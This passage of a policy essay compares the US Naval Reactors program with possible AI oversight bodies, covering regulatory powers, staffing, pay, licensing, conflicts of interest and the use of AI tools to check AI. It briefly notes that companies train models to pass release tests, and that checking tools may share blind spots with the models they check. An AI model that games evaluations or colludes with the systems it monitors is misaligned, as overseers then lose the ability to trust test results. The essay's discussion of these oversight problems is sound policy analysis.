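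An AI oversight body would also need a law to get Naval Reactors' authority over technical decisions. Naval Reactors approves a part before anyone makes it, but a regulator with Hassabis's 30 days would see a model only after the company had paid for it and wanted to sell it. Reviewers might discover a dangerous ability but not have time to find its cause. Amodei's agency could block the release, but it would still be acting at the end of the process. Another bill that Transformer describes would require companies to hire licensed auditors but not to follow their recommendations.

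An outside regulator probably shouldn't copy technical direction in full. Naval Reactors can approve almost every design detail because it is the customer, and its laboratories work for nobody else. A regulator that approved thousands of training decisions at several rival companies would become a partial designer of every model. If Crawford is right that customers who improve their contractors' designs can no longer judge them objectively, the regulator would have the same problem with those models. It would do better to seek the rights to demand information and to stop work.

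The British institute currently has neither right, and the American centre relies on voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies sign multiyear agreements tying their funding of the regulator to its access to their models, including models they use only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw one while still providing the other.

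Once a regulator had access, it could station its own engineers at each company, as the naval program does with its field representatives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than the private ones OpenAI has proposed. But the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI version might begin with a handful. A regulator that works with so few companies can easily start to see things their way. Rickover told one of his representatives not even to "let your dogs get friendly with their dogs", according to Yang. An engineer posted to an AI company would face a stronger temptation, because the company could offer a job at many times the salary.

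The naval director also controls training and has a say in who operates a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a weaker version of this power, licensing each civilian reactor operator individually. An AI law could require licences for the people who run a company's most dangerous tests or control access to its model weights. Licences for the researchers who train models would be harder to justify, because nobody has shown which of their skills make a model safer.

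A government AI project would own its systems and therefore control the technical decisions, but it would still need a law defining who could overrule its leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over important steps, such as training a new model. Rickover would probably have objected that such a committee lets everyone escape responsibility. But a board makes it less likely that one bad appointment ruins the project, a risk the naval program's law does little to prevent.

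### Conditions that AI may lack

Sailors cannot resign when a power company offers them a better job, so the Navy can count on several years of service after training them. Civil servants can leave at any time. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships that graduates repay with government service, the nearest civilian equivalent to the Navy's service requirement. Such schemes usually let graduates who leave early repay the money instead. A company offering millions could cover that debt with a small part of a signing bonus, so the scholarships would mainly retain people without such offers.

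An AI oversight body would face a much wider pay gap than the Navy, where a well-paid enlisted technician might earn up to 50% more in a civilian job. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025, and the Institute for Progress used that figure as the midpoint salary for technical staff when it estimated what the US centre needs. An AI researcher with a $2 million offer would earn about ten times that much in industry.

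A government could afford to close the pay gap for a small staff. Paying 100 engineers $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, less than a tenth of the Energy Department's share of the naval program's funding. But that is 20 times the US centre's annual appropriation, and each engineer would earn five times as much as the president. The British institute has recruited over 100 technical staff for far less, which suggests that many good people will accept lower pay for work they think is important, though it doesn't show that they will stay for 15 years.

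Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has a different answer. FedScoop reports that he told a House committee that the US centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Rickover thought the opposite: "Complex jobs cannot be accomplished effectively with transients". The cost of short tours depends on how long newcomers take to become useful. If that takes one year, a body that wants 100 fully qualified people at all times needs:

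| Average stay | Total staff | New recruits each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 200 | 100 |
| 5 years | 125 | 25 |
| 10 years | 111 | 11 |

People from AI companies might need only a few months to learn the job, and they would bring recent knowledge of how companies build models, which long-serving staff would lack. But many of them would expect to go back, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason not to annoy it. An oversight body could sensibly use people on short tours as specialists and leave the decisions to permanent staff. Naval Reactors also relied on borrowed experts until it had trained enough of its own.

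AI models may be better to practise on than reactors. Trainees can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the body's own computers and make it fail as often as they like without endangering anyone nearby. The US centre has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the British institute publishes free software for running evaluations. But companies grant access to the most advanced closed models one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, so an outside regulator's staff may train on models that behave differently from the ones they most need to understand. Staff at a government AI project could train on their own systems, as sailors do.

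Ownership of the hazard is even harder to copy. Engineers at Naval Reactors have good reason to be careful, because their office stays responsible for a reactor until its disposal. A regulator that approved a model would not run it, and once a company had published the weights, nobody could recall them. The regulator's engineers could still sign their approvals and answer for them later, but a company might replace the model within a year, long before anyone learned whether the approval had been wise. A government AI project would own its systems, but not those of foreign competitors, which could cause the same harm.

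Demand for AI oversight is also less steady than the Navy's demand for reactors. The Navy uses its reactors every day, but a successful oversight body prevents problems that the public never sees, so politicians may conclude that they can do without it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress might ignore the US centre until "some scary thing happens" and then suddenly want to strengthen it. Money that arrives after a scare can pay for computers quickly, but the body would still need years to train experts. Regular testing contracts from defence and intelligence agencies would give it work between scares. They would also give it customers that could not easily do without it, which the Army's reactor program never had.

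### One office that builds and regulates

Naval Reactors develops reactors and also decides whether they are safe. In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress did not split the naval program in this way.

The combination probably works in the Navy because fleet commanders have the strongest reason to send a submarine to sea on time, so the director can refuse without missing a goal of his own. Naval Reactors also earns no profit from a new design, and its officers and sailors sleep near the reactors. Even so, before the *Thresher* sank, its procedures gave too much weight to the reactor's safety and too little to the ship's.

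A government AI project would probably be created to build very powerful systems before rival countries did. Its leaders would themselves want to move fast, so a single director in charge of both progress and safety would face a conflict that the naval director largely avoids. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the jobs. An internal audit team would check how the project handled risk, and a monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe but have no part in managing that risk. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. This arrangement is closer to the independent authority that NASA set up after *Columbia* than to Naval Reactors, and it seems the better choice for an organisation that has not had time to test its managers.

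Some naval methods of bringing out disagreement would need changes too. Engineers at Naval Reactors sign their dissents, which lets the director question them in detail. Hastings-Woodhouse would let dissenters stay anonymous by appointing someone to argue for them. Anonymity makes sense where staff are still unsure whether their managers will punish them, though the representative may not be able to answer every technical question. The project would also need a faster channel than fortnightly letters. She suggests a system like CRITIC, which the US government created in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took a critical report to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

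The existing American centre already mixes promotion with safety. NIST lists its duties as including evaluating national security risks, acting as the industry's main contact in government, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. The centre therefore has some of Naval Reactors' conflict of interest without the power to correct the problems it finds. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's main job is economic growth. One candidate is the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security expertise, and runs Naval Reactors jointly with the Navy.

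### Is a reactor program the right model?

People who want to copy the program can argue that Rickover's starting position was similar to an AI oversight body's. In 1948 he had a few experts, a powerful new technology and companies that would do most of the work. He did not wait for the universities to produce nuclear engineers, and within about 15 years he could recruit almost entirely from new graduates. A government that cannot judge an AI company's technical claims has to take the company's word for them or rely on its former employees.

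Some evidence suggests that a stronger staff finds more weaknesses in AI models. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute discovered and none that the American centre did. Money and staff may explain the difference, but the two bodies may also have had different access to the models, or the companies may have left some findings out of their reports.

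The main objection to copying the program is that reactor engineers know what they are trying to achieve. They can require that a core can shut down with one control rod stuck out, calculate whether a design meets that requirement, and then test the result. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how engineers in high-stakes industries check a product against its written design, and the design against what the product must do in the real world. It concludes that in one sense these methods obviously don't apply to an AI as capable as a leading human, such as one that could found a huge company. Nobody could write down in advance everything such a system should do.

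If this objection is right, a naval-style program could do harm by looking more reliable than it is. Tabassi warned that when an official says a model has passed a test, the public hears that the model is safe. Uniforms, oral exams and signed approvals might strengthen that impression even if the test measured very little. But the objection applies mainly to copying the program's confidence in its standards. Researchers developing better tests will also need careful training, honest records and colleagues who disagree with them, and an oversight body can adopt these parts of the program without pretending that the science is settled.

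Expertise in AI would also go out of date faster. Naval reactors change so slowly that an engineer's knowledge stays useful for a whole career, but AI companies may replace a model in months. Tabassi also noted that once a test decides whether a company may release a model, companies start training their models to pass it. A copy of Nuclear Power School would therefore have to teach subjects that stay useful, such as statistics, computer security and the design of experiments, and retrain everyone on current systems at least once a year. Nguyen and colleagues recommend approving a company's testing and monitoring processes instead of certifying one version of a model. This would also let inspectors use the same skills for longer.

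### Using AI to check AI

An oversight body will almost certainly use AI tools, since its staff cannot read everything that the systems under test produce. Staff shortages add to the pressure to use them. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture thought cuts had made human review of the department's AI systems impractical. Rickover, by contrast, kept automation in his reactors to a minimum.

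Evaluators learn to judge a model by reading its output and finding out later what they missed. If an AI tool does the reading, new staff may never learn to do this, and experienced staff may lose the skill. There is some evidence of such a loss in medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients examined before and after might explain part of the drop.

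Airline pilots lose some skills faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots of highly automated airliners in a simulator. Most could still fly by hand reasonably well, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Judgement is the oversight skill most like these mental tasks, so an evaluator might keep running tests correctly while getting worse at noticing results that make no sense.

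The naval practice of regular drills suggests a remedy. Staff could read a random sample of records before seeing the AI tool's verdict, and supervisors could hide known faults in the sample and score both the people and the tool. The size of the sample matters. If 1% of records contain a fault, the chance that a sample of *n* records includes at least one is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If one record in a hundred has a fault, a random sample of 100 records has about a 63% chance of including at least one faulty record, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. If the fault occurs in one record in a thousand, the staff would have to read about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of encountering it, and they might still overlook it. Reading by hand can therefore keep people in practice and show whether the tool makes common mistakes, but it is a poor way to find rare ones.

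Some AI tools may also share weaknesses with the systems they check, especially if the same company built both. A reactor instrument can fail, but it won't miss a particular fault because of a link to the reactor's designer. An oversight body could reduce this risk by checking each company's models with another company's tools. It could also build its own tool, which would give its engineers experience building a system as well as inspecting one.
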